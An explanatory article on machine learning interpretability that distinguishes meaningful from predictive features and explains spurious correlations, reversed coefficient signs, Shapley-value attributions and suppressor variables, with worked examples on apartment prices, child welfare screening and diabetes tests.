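# Meaningful and Predictive Features: Spurious Correlations and Unexpected Signs in Machine Learning Models

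## What "meaningful" and "predictive" mean

A machine learning model is a rule, derived by an algorithm from past cases, that turns known facts about a case into a prediction. The known facts are the model's features, and the quantity or label it predicts is its target. A feature is *predictive* if it correlates with the target in the data, for whatever reason. It is *meaningful* if the people who use the model have reason to believe that it is related to the target. Many features are both, but some are only one or the other. A model may therefore rely on a correlation that looks senseless to its users, or ignore something they expect to matter. A related mismatch occurs when a familiar feature affects the prediction in the opposite direction to the one they expect.

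The chapter *Shapley Values* in Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* uses the example of a model that predicts apartment prices. Its features are the floor area, the storey, whether there is a park nearby and whether the building bans cats, and its target is the price in euros. Training adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the known prices of many apartments. It does not check why a feature is associated with the price. If apartments with a cat ban sold for less in the data, the model can use the ban to predict a lower price, whether buyers dislike such bans or the bans happen to be common in run-down buildings.

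### The four combinations

The definitions come from *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022). The group, mostly at MIT, had built models or explanation tools for social workers, teachers of online courses, security analysts, surgeons and satellite operators. They thought the usual phrase, "interpretable feature", was too vague to be useful. They reviewed 106 papers that used it or an equivalent, and only 30 gave even a brief definition or measure. Seven of those 30 used it to mean only that humans had chosen or built the feature, or would have chosen something like it.

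They split the phrase into separate properties. Some mainly concern the people who build models. These include "predictive", "model-compatible" (the model accepts the feature without an error) and "model-ready" (the feature is in the final form the model expects, for instance after rescaling). Other properties concern people who act on the predictions. A readable feature contains no unfamiliar codes, a human-worded one is phrased as its users would phrase it, and an understandable one refers to something in the world that they can reason about. "Meaningful" belongs to a last group, of properties that anyone might want. This group also covers abstract concepts (such as a student's "participation", which sums up hours of video and homework attempts), trackable features, which users can trace back to the raw data, and simulatable features, which they could recompute themselves.

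The running example is an imaginary model that predicts a car's maximum speed. Its features illustrate three of the four combinations of meaningful or not and predictive or not, and a hiring model can illustrate the fourth.

| | Predictive | Not predictive |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaningful** | Horsepower | Previous work experience, for predicting whether a new employee will stay |
| **Not meaningful** | x12, an engineered feature | Car colour |

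Horsepower is both meaningful and predictive of a car's speed. The feature x12, the output of some calculation on the data, is predictive because it correlates with speed, but it isn't meaningful because a driver wouldn't understand its name. Colour is normally neither, since it has no connection with speed and nobody expects one. Zytek and colleagues add that colour could become predictive if faster cars happened to come in similar colours. Like x12, it would then be predictive but not meaningful, because drivers would still not expect a connection with speed.

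Belief in the value of work experience is widespread, which makes it a good fourth case. In LSE Business Review, a blog of the London School of Economics, four management researchers cited an analysis of online job advertisements in which over 80% required or preferred experience. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019), by the same four researchers, had pooled 81 independent samples of workers. Experience from before the hire correlated .06 with job performance, which accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation in performance, and .00 with turnover (whether people left). Experience in relevant tasks or occupations did hardly better, at .07. The researchers suggest that years in a job do not show how well someone did it, and that skills may not carry over to a different organisation. Among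 the exceptions, experience predicted performance somewhat better when workers had only just started. "Predictive" is therefore always relative to a target and a set of data, and a feature that is useless for one target may be of some use for another.

### A belief, and whose belief

"Predictive" describes the data, while "meaningful" describes what a person believes about a feature. The same feature can therefore be meaningful to one user and not to another, and a user's belief can be wrong.

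*'Full moon madness' in the ER* (Selby, 2015) cites a survey in which more than 40% of medical staff believed that lunar phases can affect human behaviour. Those staff would consider moon phase a meaningful feature in a model that forecasts how busy an emergency department will be, while many of their colleagues would find it absurd. The evidence mostly supports the colleagues. *No influence of moon phases on emergency trauma admission* (Migliorini, Maffulli and colleagues, 2025) compared the illuminated share of the moon with daily admissions, covering 53,594 patients, and found a correlation of −0.03, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

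However, Gokcen, Yilmaz and Tig (2026), in *Does "transylvania effect" oversway emergent psychiatric presentations?*, counted 4,488 psychiatric emergencies at one Turkish hospital and found more at both the full moon and the new moon. This is limited evidence, because it comes from one hospital and, as they acknowledge, most of the literature disputes the effect. But the pattern they report shows a weakness in the usual test, the standard correlation coefficient, which measures how well a straight line fits. If visits rose at both times, the coefficient could be near zero even if a flexible model could use the moon's phase to predict them. "Correlates" therefore has to mean any observed relationship, straight or curved.

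People also disagree about less exotic features. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 people in the United States about ten kinds of information used by COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating the risk that a defendant will offend. Respondents rated whether each kind was relevant to a bail decision and whether it could cause a defendant to breach bail. The researchers scored agreement from 0 (answers spread evenly over the scale) to 1 (identical answers). Among the 196 crowd workers whose ratings they report in detail, agreement about relevance exceeded 0.5 for only some features, and agreement about causation stayed below 0.5 for all ten. Relevance to a decision is close to, though not identical with, a relation to the target, so these results suggest that a developer who wants "meaningful features" has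 to ask to whom they should be meaningful.

### Neither "understandable" nor "causal"

A feature can be clear and still have no evident link to the target. Car colour, for example, is understandable but not meaningful. In child welfare, a screener knew what "parents missing date of birth" meant but could not see why it should lower a child's estimated risk. A feature can also be meaningful without being understandable. In the car example, this happens to horsepower after rescaling, since few drivers can reason about a horsepower of 0.8. What counts as understandable also varies with the audience. *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models* (Zewe, 2022) reports that intensive-care clinicians wanted to see how summary figures related to the original heart-rate values, while education researchers preferred their data combined into terms like "participation".

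Causation is a stronger requirement than meaningfulness, and Zytek and colleagues left it out of their taxonomy as a subject for separate discussion. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a common view, on which a relationship is causal if changing one variable changes the other, and gives the example of tides and moonlight. The moon's phase affects both the range of the tide and the brightness of the night, so a model could predict tides fairly well from brightness, but lighting the beach with floodlights would not change the tide. Someone who knows the astronomy has good reason to believe that brightness and tides are related, so brightness is meaningful and predictive even though it does not cause the tides.

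### Spurious correlations

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. By that definition, the link between tides and moonlight is spurious, even though it is dependable. In practice, the concern is narrower, that a correlation may hold in the training data for a reason that does not apply elsewhere. Such correlations have three main sources.

- Coincidence. In a small sample, air pollution may seem to follow the phases of the moon, and a new sample makes the pattern disappear.
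- A common cause, such as the moon's phase behind both the tides and the brightness of the night.
- The way people collected the data. Photographers tend to find cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so an image classifier can learn to tell the animals apart by the background and then take a cow on sand for a camel.

Researchers do not agree on a definition of spurious correlation. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) describes spurious correlations as coincidental or due to an external variable, yet its formal definition requires that the spurious attribute be "non-predictive" of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) argues that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, so a correlation's strength should not determine whether it counts as spurious. This seems right. If every photographed cow stood on grass, grass would predict cows perfectly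 in those photographs, but a classifier that relied on grass would still fail to recognize cows in the desert.

Usage in the field is looser still. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine learning papers on the subject and found that only 4% used causality to explain what was wrong with a correlation. In 44% the objection was that the correlation would not generalise, and in 36% that it was not relevant to the task, which comes close to calling the feature meaningless. (A paper could fall into more than one category.) They conclude that spuriousness lies "in the eye of the beholder". That is a fair description of how researchers decide which correlations to worry about, but it goes too far if applied to the failures themselves, since anyone can check whether a classifier mistakes a cow for a camel.

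### Signs and contributions

Users who believe a feature matters usually also have a view about the direction of its effect. The *sign* of a feature is positive if a higher value raises the model's prediction and negative if a higher value lowers it. The *expected sign* is the sign a user believes the feature should have. Most buyers would expect a positive sign for floor area.

A linear model's prediction is a weighted sum, β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ, where each x is a feature value and each β its weight, so the sign of a feature is the sign of its weight. In more flexible models, a feature may have no single sign, because the prediction can rise with the feature up to a point and then fall.

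What users mostly see, however, is a *contribution*, the amount that an explanation method credits to one feature in one prediction. In Molnar's example the model puts an apartment at €300,000, against an average prediction of €310,000. The park contributes +€30,000, the area of 50 square metres +€10,000, the second floor nothing and the cat ban −€50,000. These add up to −€10,000, the gap between this apartment and the average. For a linear model the contribution of feature j is

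φⱼ = βⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]),

the weight times the distance between this apartment's value and the average value. For other models, the Shapley method (which comes from game theory) compares predictions with the feature's real value and with a value from a randomly drawn apartment. It repeats this for every combination of the other features, eight combinations in the case of the cat ban, and takes a weighted average of the differences.

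A feature can contribute positively to a prediction even when its coefficient is negative. Suppose one linear model adds €2,000 per square metre and the average apartment has 45 square metres. A 50-square-metre apartment gets +€10,000 for being larger than average. Suppose another model subtracts €1,000 per square metre and the average is 60. The same apartment again gets +€10,000, this time for being smaller than average. A buyer who saw only the contribution could not tell which model sensibly raises the price for extra space.

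The direction of a feature's contribution matters to people who work with explanations. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 19 of 25 data scientists called it critical information.

### Held-out data and new domains

Developers normally test a model on held-out data, cases from the same source that they kept out of training. Another chapter of Molnar's book, *Data and Models*, does this with 728 days of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. It uses two thirds of the days for training and the rest for testing, and on the test days a random forest misses the true count by 672 bicycles on average. That figure is a fair guide to the model's error on other days in the same city and period, but not in a city with different weather and commuting habits, which would be a new *domain*. A model's accuracy in a new domain is called out-of-domain accuracy,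 and the model *generalises* to that domain to the extent that it remains accurate there.

The two tests detect different faults. Testing on held-out data usually exposes a coincidence, because a chance pattern seldom repeats in new cases, but it doesn't expose a fault in how the data were gathered, because the held-out photographs of cows also have grass in them.

How much performance a model loses in a new domain varies widely and depends on the measure used. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a neural network that was tested on older trauma patients after its original test data. It still detected about 85% of true cases, but the share of unaffected patients it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%. For intensive care, *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* found milder losses than earlier studies had suggested,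 at least in how well models ranked patients by risk. In one sepsis competition, though, scores on a measure that rewarded timely warnings were worse in a new hospital than the score for making no predictions. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine newer models, large and pretrained for data in tables, and all of them lost performance when the data shifted, with gaps from 0.003 to 0.060. These losses need not come from meaningless features, since older patients, for example, may have different anatomy or poorer scans.

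The claim "generalises better" is also incomplete without a named domain. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds under every possible change in the data, and that researchers rarely specify which changes they mean.

Two questions need evidence. The first is whether people reject a model, follow it anyway or change their minds when its features or signs do not match their beliefs, and whether they are right to do so. The second is whether models that use only meaningful features generalise better. Zytek and colleagues wrote that they "may", but warned in the same paper that the restriction could reduce accuracy and hide real patterns that nobody had thought of. Even the broader question of whether interpretable models of any kind behave differently from opaque ones in new domains "remains largely unanswered", according to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a study of models that add up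 the separate effects of single features and pairs of features.

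## Why a model's sign can differ from the sign people expect

People who expect floor area to raise the price of a home usually mean either that larger homes sell for more or that an extension would make a home more valuable. The first is a *marginal association*, the relation between a feature and the target ignoring all other features, and the second is a causal effect. The weight of a feature in a linear model, also called its *coefficient*, instead measures a *conditional association*, which is the average difference in the target between cases that differ by one unit in that feature and are the same in every other feature of the model.

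Kennedy (2005), in *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?*, collected 40 puzzling regression results, mostly from economics. In one of them, a model predicts a house's price from its floor area, the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and whether it has a family room, and the family room gets a negative coefficient. The coefficient compares houses with the same floor area, so a house with a family room must have less space for something else, such as a dining room or larger bedrooms. The negative sign therefore doesn't mean that buyers dislike family rooms. Building a new family room also adds floor area, which raises the predicted price. If the model adds $150 per square foot and subtracts $5,000 for a family room, building a 600-square-foot family room onto the house raises the prediction by $90,000 − $5,000 = $85,000.

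Kennedy also gives the example of a model of auction prices for young racehorses. The mother's prize money had a positive coefficient, but her number of wins had a negative one. Among mares with the same total prize money, those with more wins had earned less per win. His remedy was to replace the two features with one, prize money per win.

A conditional association may not be a causal effect either. Knaeble and Dutter (2015), in *Reversals of Least-Squares Estimates and Model-Independent Estimation for Directions of Unique Effects*, note that the type of school a student attends can help predict test scores, but the effect of moving the student to another school is much harder to establish.

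### The arithmetic with two features

Two features are enough for a sign to reverse. Take a target y and features x₁ and x₂, all standardised, which means rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations of the two features with the target, and r₁₂ their correlation with each other. In a model with x₂ alone, its weight would simply be r₂. With both features, least squares (the usual fitting method) chooses the weights b₁ and b₂ that minimise the mean squared error:

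E[(y − b₁x₁ − b₂x₂)²] = 1 + b₁² + b₂² − 2b₁r₁ − 2b₂r₂ + 2b₁b₂r₁₂

Setting the derivative for each weight to zero gives two equations:

r₁ = b₁ + b₂r₁₂

r₂ = b₂ + b₁r₁₂

Substituting b₁ = r₁ − b₂r₁₂ into the equation for r₂ and solving gives

b₂ = (r₂ − r₁r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

The formula for b₁ is the same with the subscripts 1 and 2 swapped. The denominator is positive unless the two features are perfectly correlated, so the sign of b₂ depends only on the numerator. Feature 2 gets a negative weight whenever r₂ < r₁r₁₂, even if r₂ is positive.

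Suppose that y is the price of an apartment, x₁ its floor area and x₂ its number of rooms, with r₁ = 0.5, r₂ = 0.3 and r₁₂ = 0.8. Then

b₁ = (0.5 − 0.3 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.26 / 0.36 = 0.72

b₂ = (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.64) = −0.10 / 0.36 = −0.28

Apartments with more rooms sell for more, but the model lowers its prediction for each extra room. Both can be true because, in the equation for r₂, the correlation of 0.30 is the sum of the weight on rooms, −0.28, and b₁r₁₂ = 0.58. The second term arises because apartments with more rooms also tend to be larger.

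The negative weight on rooms makes the predictions more accurate. A model with floor area alone would predict 0.5x₁. Apartments whose room count is one standard deviation above average are, on average, 0.8 standard deviations above average in area, so this model would predict an average price 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 standard deviations above the mean. Their actual average is only 0.3 above. The model therefore overestimates the prices of apartments with many rooms, and a negative weight on rooms corrects the error. If two apartments have the same area, the one with more rooms has smaller rooms. Adding the room count raises R², the share of the variation in price that the model explains, from 0.25 to 0.278. If the developer didn't allow a negative weight, the best model would leave rooms out, and R² would stay at 0.25.

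Wuensch (2013), in *Multiple R2 and Partial Correlation/Regression Coefficients*, explains the same result through residuals, the parts of a variable that another variable fails to predict. Predicting the number of rooms from area leaves one set of residuals, and predicting price from area leaves another. b₂ is the slope for predicting the price residuals from the room residuals. In the example, the covariance of the two sets is −0.10 and the variance of the room residuals is 0.36. Dividing the first by the second again gives −0.28.

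If r₁ and r₂ stay at 0.5 and 0.3, the outcome depends entirely on how closely the two features are related:

| Correlation between features (r₁₂) | b₁ | b₂ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 1.21 | −0.79 | 0.37 |

When the two features correlate at 0.9, b₂ is far larger in size than the 0.30 it would be alone, and together the features explain more (0.37) than the sum of what each explains alone (0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34). IBM's support page *Unexpected sign in regression coefficients* describes a customer's query about this combination: two features that both correlate positively with the target, a large negative coefficient for one of them, and an R² above the sum of the separate ones. The customer had assumed that correlated features could only make each other less useful. The formula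 also gives a nonzero weight to a feature with r₂ = 0, called a suppressor, if it correlates with a useful one.

### Chance

The arithmetic so far treats the correlations as known. In practice a developer estimates them from a sample, and the correlation between features that can reverse a sign also makes the sign harder to estimate. With n cases, the standard error of b₂ (the typical size of its sampling error) is roughly

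√[(1 − R²) / ((n − 3)(1 − r₁₂²))]

In the apartment example, the standard error of the weight on the number of rooms is 0.21 with 50 apartments and 0.045 with 1,000. An estimate of −0.28 from the small sample is therefore compatible with a true weight of zero, or even a slightly positive one. The same estimate from the large sample would be good evidence that, among apartments of equal size, price falls as the number of rooms rises.

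In Wuensch's teaching data, students rated 50 university courses, and the target was the overall quality of the lectures. The grade students expected correlates +0.30 with that rating, and class size correlates −0.24. Both signs reverse in a model that also includes ratings of the teaching, the exams and the instructor's knowledge. The coefficient for expected grade becomes −0.18, with a standard error of 0.17, and the one for class size becomes positive but is no more certain. Fifty courses are too few to settle either sign, so the model doesn't show that students prefer large classes when the teaching is equally good.

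Kennedy gives a similar example from economics. A model that predicts coffee demand over time from the prices of coffee and tea can give the coffee price a positive coefficient, as if people bought more coffee when it became more expensive. The two prices rise and fall together, so the data contain little information about what happens when only one changes. Using the ratio of the two prices as a single feature avoids the problem.

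A narrow range of feature values, like a small sample, can give a coefficient the wrong sign by chance. Suppose each square metre adds €2,000 to the price of an apartment, and other factors make prices vary with a standard deviation of €30,000. In a sample of 100 apartments whose areas have a standard deviation of 15 square metres, the standard error of the area coefficient is about €200, so the estimate will almost certainly be positive. If the apartments are nearly all the same size, with a standard deviation of one square metre, the standard error is about €3,000, and the estimate will be negative in about one sample in four.

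The range of the data also matters when a model fits a curve. In one of Kennedy's examples, a model of house prices includes both the number of rooms and its square, and the number of rooms itself gets a negative coefficient. That coefficient is part of the curve that best fits the larger houses. The curve also implies that an extra room lowers the price of a very small house, but the data had few or no houses that small.

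A single unusual case can also produce an unexpected sign. A regression of infant mortality on the number of doctors per thousand people, using data on the 50 US states and the District of Columbia, gave a positive coefficient for doctors. The District has pockets of extreme poverty and, as the capital, an unusually large number of doctors. When it was excluded, the unexpected sign disappeared.

In *The Independent Sign Bias*, Pazzani and Bay (1999) fitted ordinary linear regressions to six data sets, on subjects from car mileage to dementia tests, and counted the features whose sign differed from the sign they had when used alone. They found 23 such reversals, with at least one in every data set and seven in the dementia data. For example, in a model of the quality of computer science departments, more publications per faculty member was associated with a lower rating. When they used a procedure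 that adds a feature only if it significantly improves the fit, four reversals remained, one of them in a model of baseball players' salaries. The other 19 were not necessarily accidents, because a real reversal can depend on a correlated feature that the procedure left out.

Pazzani and Bay list several causes of wrong signs, drawing on a 1976 article by the statistician Mullet. One is a coefficient that does not differ significantly from zero. They write that its sign does not matter because the coefficient is too small to affect the equation much. This is true when the coefficient really is small, but when features are closely correlated, a coefficient can be both large and uncertain. It then affects both individual predictions and the explanations users see.

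### Omitted variables and Simpson's paradox

An unexpected sign can also come from a feature that the model lacks. In a study of women's health that Kennedy cites, researchers asked women whether they smoked and found that the smokers were more likely to be alive 20 years later. This could happen if the non-smokers were mostly older women, and adding age to the model resolved the problem. An unrecorded treatment can also produce an unexpected sign if doctors give the most intensive care to patients with a known risk factor.

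The arithmetic is the reverse of that in the apartment example. If the developer has no data on floor area, the weight on rooms is r₂ = b₂ + b₁r₁₂ = 0.30 instead of −0.28. Most people expect this positive sign, but it appears because the model omits floor area, and the fuller model gives rooms a negative weight. So a sign that matches expectations doesn't prove that a model has separated the effects of its features.

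Another sample with the same mix of ages would probably also show the smokers' higher survival rate, so it was not a sampling accident. Smoking status would even help predict who survived if age were unavailable. But the sign can't be used to judge how smoking affects health, and it would probably reverse in a population where smokers and non-smokers did not differ in age.

When the omitted variable divides cases into groups, the reversal can be an instance of *Simpson's paradox*, in which one population has the higher rate overall but the lower rate within every group. An invented example with two university departments shows how this happens.

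| Admitted | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Department A | 48 of 80 (60%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Department B | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Both | 52 of 100 (52%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

Women are admitted at a higher rate than men in each department, but most women apply to the department that rejects most applicants. A linear model with sex as its only feature predicts a chance of admission 19 percentage points lower for women than for men. When department is added as a feature, the model predicts a chance 5 points higher for women than for men in the same department.

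Similarly, women applying to graduate school at the University of California at Berkeley had a lower admission rate than men overall, but a higher one in most departments. The overall figure is the better basis for predicting an applicant's chances from sex alone, while the departmental figures are more relevant to whether the people making the decisions favoured men. Even the departmental figures aren't enough to establish that, because the men and women who applied may not have been equally qualified.

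### Errors in computation and coding

Some wrong signs come from numerical error and reflect nothing about the world. Pazzani and Bay note that some fitting procedures lose numerical precision when features differ enormously in magnitude, such as incomes in the tens of thousands and rates below one. They standardised every variable before fitting to avoid this.

A sign can be unexpected because of how a variable is coded, sometimes by mistake. Kennedy mentions a measure of consumer confidence on which low numbers meant high confidence, so a sensible relation appeared with a negative sign. He also tells of economists who spent whole seminars explaining a wrong sign before discovering that their software had reversed the coding of the target. Checking the coding and refitting the model with different software take little effort, so it makes sense to do both before looking for a deeper explanation.

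Kennedy considers a wrong sign useful because it often reveals a fault in the theory, the data or the method. But he warns against changing a model until the expected sign appears. In one study of stock prices and the weather, the sign for bad weather changed when the researchers defined "bad" by different levels of cloud and humidity, so someone could have produced either sign by choosing the definition. A developer who tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with plausible signs risks choosing the result in the same way, and the model's users will have no way of knowing.

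### When an added variable can reverse a sign

Since another variable can always be added, it might seem that no sign is ever secure. Knaeble and Dutter worked out exactly what it takes to reverse one. Suppose a model has a feature x and a developer adds a set of variables u. They prove that the sign of x's coefficient reverses if and only if

R(u,x) × R(u,y) × r(x̂,ŷ) / r(x,y) > 1

Here r(x,y) is the correlation between the feature and the target. R(u,x) measures how well the added variables jointly predict the feature, and R(u,y) measures how well they predict the target, both on a scale from 0 to 1. r(x̂,ŷ) is the correlation between those two predictions. If the model already has other features, the same condition applies to the residuals left after removing what those features predict.

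With one added variable, the condition reduces to the one derived above. In the apartment example, adding floor area to a model based on rooms gives 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.33, so the sign reverses.

Because a correlation can never exceed 1, a simpler condition is enough to rule out a reversal. If R(u,x) × R(u,y) is smaller than the absolute value of r(x,y), adding some or all of the variables in u cannot reverse the sign. Knaeble and Dutter illustrate this with data from 155 countries, where a United Nations index of human development correlates 0.91 with average cholesterol. Meat consumption correlates about 0.8 with each. The product is 0.66, well below 0.91, so controlling for meat consumption cannot reverse the sign for development.

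For a larger set of variables they offer a second test, based on the sum of the standardised feature and target. To reverse the sign for development, the added variables would have to explain more than 96% of the variation in that sum. Meat, milk, eggs, fish and animal fat together explained 84%, so no combination of the five could do it. (They chose the data to demonstrate the method and drew no conclusions about diet.)

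The result implies that a feature's sign is easiest to reverse when the feature correlates weakly with the target. If that correlation is 0.3, adding one variable that correlates 0.55 with both the feature and the target is enough to reverse the sign. If it is 0.91, a variable equally correlated with both would need correlations above 0.95. Knaeble and Dutter compare their approach to an argument that helped to establish that smoking causes lung cancer. The association was so strong that any hidden factor that explained it would have had to be at least as closely tied to the disease as smoking was, and nobody had found such a factor.

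Pairwise correlations alone are not enough to apply the rule. Knaeble and Dutter construct data in which two variables each correlate arbitrarily weakly with both the feature and the target, yet reverse the sign of the feature's coefficient when both are added to the model. In another example, a variable uncorrelated with either the feature or the target reverses the sign because it changes the role of a feature already in the model. The theorem concerns only the sign of a coefficient, which can stay the same while the coefficient shrinks almost to zero.

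### How a risk factor comes to look protective

Many users see feature contributions rather than coefficients. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, a popular version of the Shapley method that is often used to compute these contributions. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value.

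*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) and *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) both prove this for independent features. In that case, learning one feature's value changes the expected prediction by the same amount no matter which other features are known, so averaging over combinations of the other features doesn't change that amount.

Under this formula, a feature that raises risk has a negative contribution whenever its value is below average. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu et al., 2021) describes such a case in a tool for child welfare screeners in Colorado, who decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The tool's linear model uses 461 features to estimate how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. The display listed one child's two past referrals to the authorities as lowering the risk, because the average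 referred child had more.

Suppose the model adds 0.05 to its risk estimate for each past referral, and the average is five. The contribution of two referrals is

0.05 × (2 − 5) = −0.15

and the display shows it as protective. A screener may reasonably object that two earlier reports are a warning. In the model they are, because a child with no referrals would get 0.05 × (0 − 5) = −0.25, which is 0.10 lower. The screener is comparing the child with one who has never been reported, while the display compares the child with the average case.

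The displayed sign therefore depends on the choice of comparison, or *baseline*. With a baseline of zero referrals, the same two referrals would contribute +0.10. But zero is not always a natural choice. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use a model with a feature for sex that a developer can code with either men or women as 0. The two versions make identical predictions, but with a zero baseline, being male contributes nothing in one and −10 in the other. Using the mean as the baseline removes this discrepancy.

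When features are correlated, a feature's contribution can have opposite signs depending on how the method fills in values for the features it treats as unknown. For *marginal* Shapley values, the method draws them from the whole data set, ignoring what is known about the case. For *conditional* Shapley values, it draws them from cases that match the known features. For example, suppose an apartment is one standard deviation above average in both area and rooms, the weights are 0.72 and −0.28 as before, and the features follow a normal distribution. The prediction is then 0.44 above average.

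- With marginal values, the formula above still applies, and rooms contribute −0.28.
- With conditional values, learning the number of rooms first raises the expected prediction by 0.30, because it suggests a large apartment. Learning it after the area lowers the prediction from 0.50 to 0.44. The average of +0.30 and −0.06 is a contribution of +0.12.

The conditional version is closer to the marginal association that most users have in mind. However, as Chen and colleagues note, it spreads credit among correlated features, including some that the model may not use. A developer could switch to it and turn an unexpected sign into an expected one without changing any predictions, so the expected sign would not be evidence that the model had improved.

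The problem is worst when one feature completely determines another. The Colorado model had the child's age as a number and also a set of yes-or-no features for age bands, such as "less than 1 year old". Suppose it adds 0.02 for each year of age and 0.50 for children under one, with an average age of eight and one child in ten under one. For a newborn, the contributions are

age: 0.02 × (0 − 8) = −0.16

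under one: 0.50 × (1 − 0.10) = +0.45

The display would show an age of zero as protective and being under one as a serious risk. Neither sign means much by itself, because a child cannot be both under one and eight years old, so nobody can change one feature while holding the other fixed. If the bands cover all ages, their separate weights are also not unique. Adding 0.3 to every band's weight and subtracting 0.3 from the model's constant term changes each band's contribution but leaves all predictions the same. Only the sum of the contributions is stable, and for the newborn it is +0.29. Zytek and colleagues merged the bands into one category in their tool and added up the contributions.

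Screeners also asked for "what-if" explanations of how changing a child's situation could reduce the risk, which is a question about causes. The tool let them change a value and see the new score, but they worried that users might take the result as advice. Zytek and colleagues also observed that such explanations made people more likely to interpret the model as causal. The model had learned associations, so entering fewer past referrals lowers the score without making the child safer.

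## Useful features with no link to the target, and sensible features with no signal

A *suppressor* is a feature that improves predictions without correlating with the target. Suppose a cook weighs flour in a different bowl each time, and the scale shows the combined weight of the flour and the bowl. The bowl's weight alone does not help predict how much flour it holds, but subtracting it from the reading gives the exact amount.

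### How a suppressor works

Let z, the target, be the weight of the flour and d the weight of the bowl, both measured as differences from their averages. Suppose they are independent and each has a variance of 1. The model has two features, the reading x₁ = z + d and the bowl x₂ = d. Their correlations with the target are

corr(x₁, z) = 1/√2 = 0.71

corr(x₂, z) = 0

With the reading alone, the best prediction is 0.5x₁, and R² is only 0.5 because half of the variation in the reading comes from the bowls. With both features, the model can compute

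x₁ − x₂ = z + d − d = z

which is exactly right, so R² rises to 1 and least squares gives the bowl a weight of −1. This doesn't mean that heavy bowls tend to hold less flour. It means that if two readings are the same, the one with the heavier bowl includes less flour.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a reading that is ordinary for a 70-year-old may be high for a 30-year-old. A model that includes age can correct for this. If high blood pressure raises the predicted risk, age will get a negative weight, though most users would expect a positive one.

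*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In its simplified model, 15% of patients have diabetes. The glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. After 20 grams of carbohydrate, a reading of 125 means a 96% probability of diabetes. After 60 grams, the same reading means only about 3%, because breakfast accounts for most of the excess over 85. Shapley values therefore show a large breakfast as lowering the risk of diabetes, although the two are unrelated in this model.

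A feature with a real link to the target can behave the same way. In a second artificial data set, Martin and Haufe predict diabetes from body mass index (BMI) and two measures of blood sugar. On its own, a high BMI is associated with more diabetes, but its Shapley values are negative because it offers another explanation for high blood sugar.

A suppressor differs from a spurious correlation, though one object can play either role. If a watermark appears mainly on photographs of horses, it correlates with the label, and a classifier can use it as a shortcut. If it appears equally often on all photographs but overlaps the animal, it contains no information about the label. As *Feature salience* (2026) points out, the best classifier may still use the watermark to remove its effect on the image of the animal.

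Suppressors can also fail in a new domain. Suppose another kitchen has a scale that subtracts the bowl's weight automatically. There x₁ already equals z, but the old model still subtracts d and predicts z − d. Its mean squared error is 1, no better than always predicting the average.

### Which explanation methods credit a suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how common explanation methods treat a suppressor. Their target z is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The feature x₁ is z plus noise, and x₂ is noise alone. The two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation c. The weights of the best possible classifier have the ratio

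w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

so it uses the suppressor whenever the noises are correlated. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as that of the only informative feature. Keeping just the features with the largest weights would therefore not remove it.

For each method, they derived the importance it gives to x₂ when c is not zero.

| Method | What it measures | Credits the suppressor? |
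|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the output after a small change in the feature | Yes |
| Pixel flipping | Rise in error after removing the feature | Yes |
| Permutation importance | Rise in error after shuffling the feature's values among cases | Yes |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output at each value of the feature, ignoring its correlation with other features | Yes |
| SHAP, marginal or conditional | Shapley contributions to one prediction | Yes |
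| LIME | Weights of a simple model that imitates the original near one case | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Sum of gradients on a path from a baseline to the case | Yes |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change to the case that would alter the decision | Yes |
| Pattern | Covariance between the feature and the output | No |
| M-plot | Average output among real cases with each value of the feature | No |
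| FIRM | How much that average varies | No |
| Shapley shares of R², from one model | The feature's share of the explained variation | No |

In the kitchen example, the model's output equals the weight of the flour, which is uncorrelated with the weight of the bowl. A method that compares the bowl's weight with the output across real cases gives the bowl no importance. If a method instead changes the bowl's weight but not the reading, the output changes. In the kitchen, though, a heavier bowl would also raise the reading, and the two changes would cancel out. Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question what it means for a model to use a feature.

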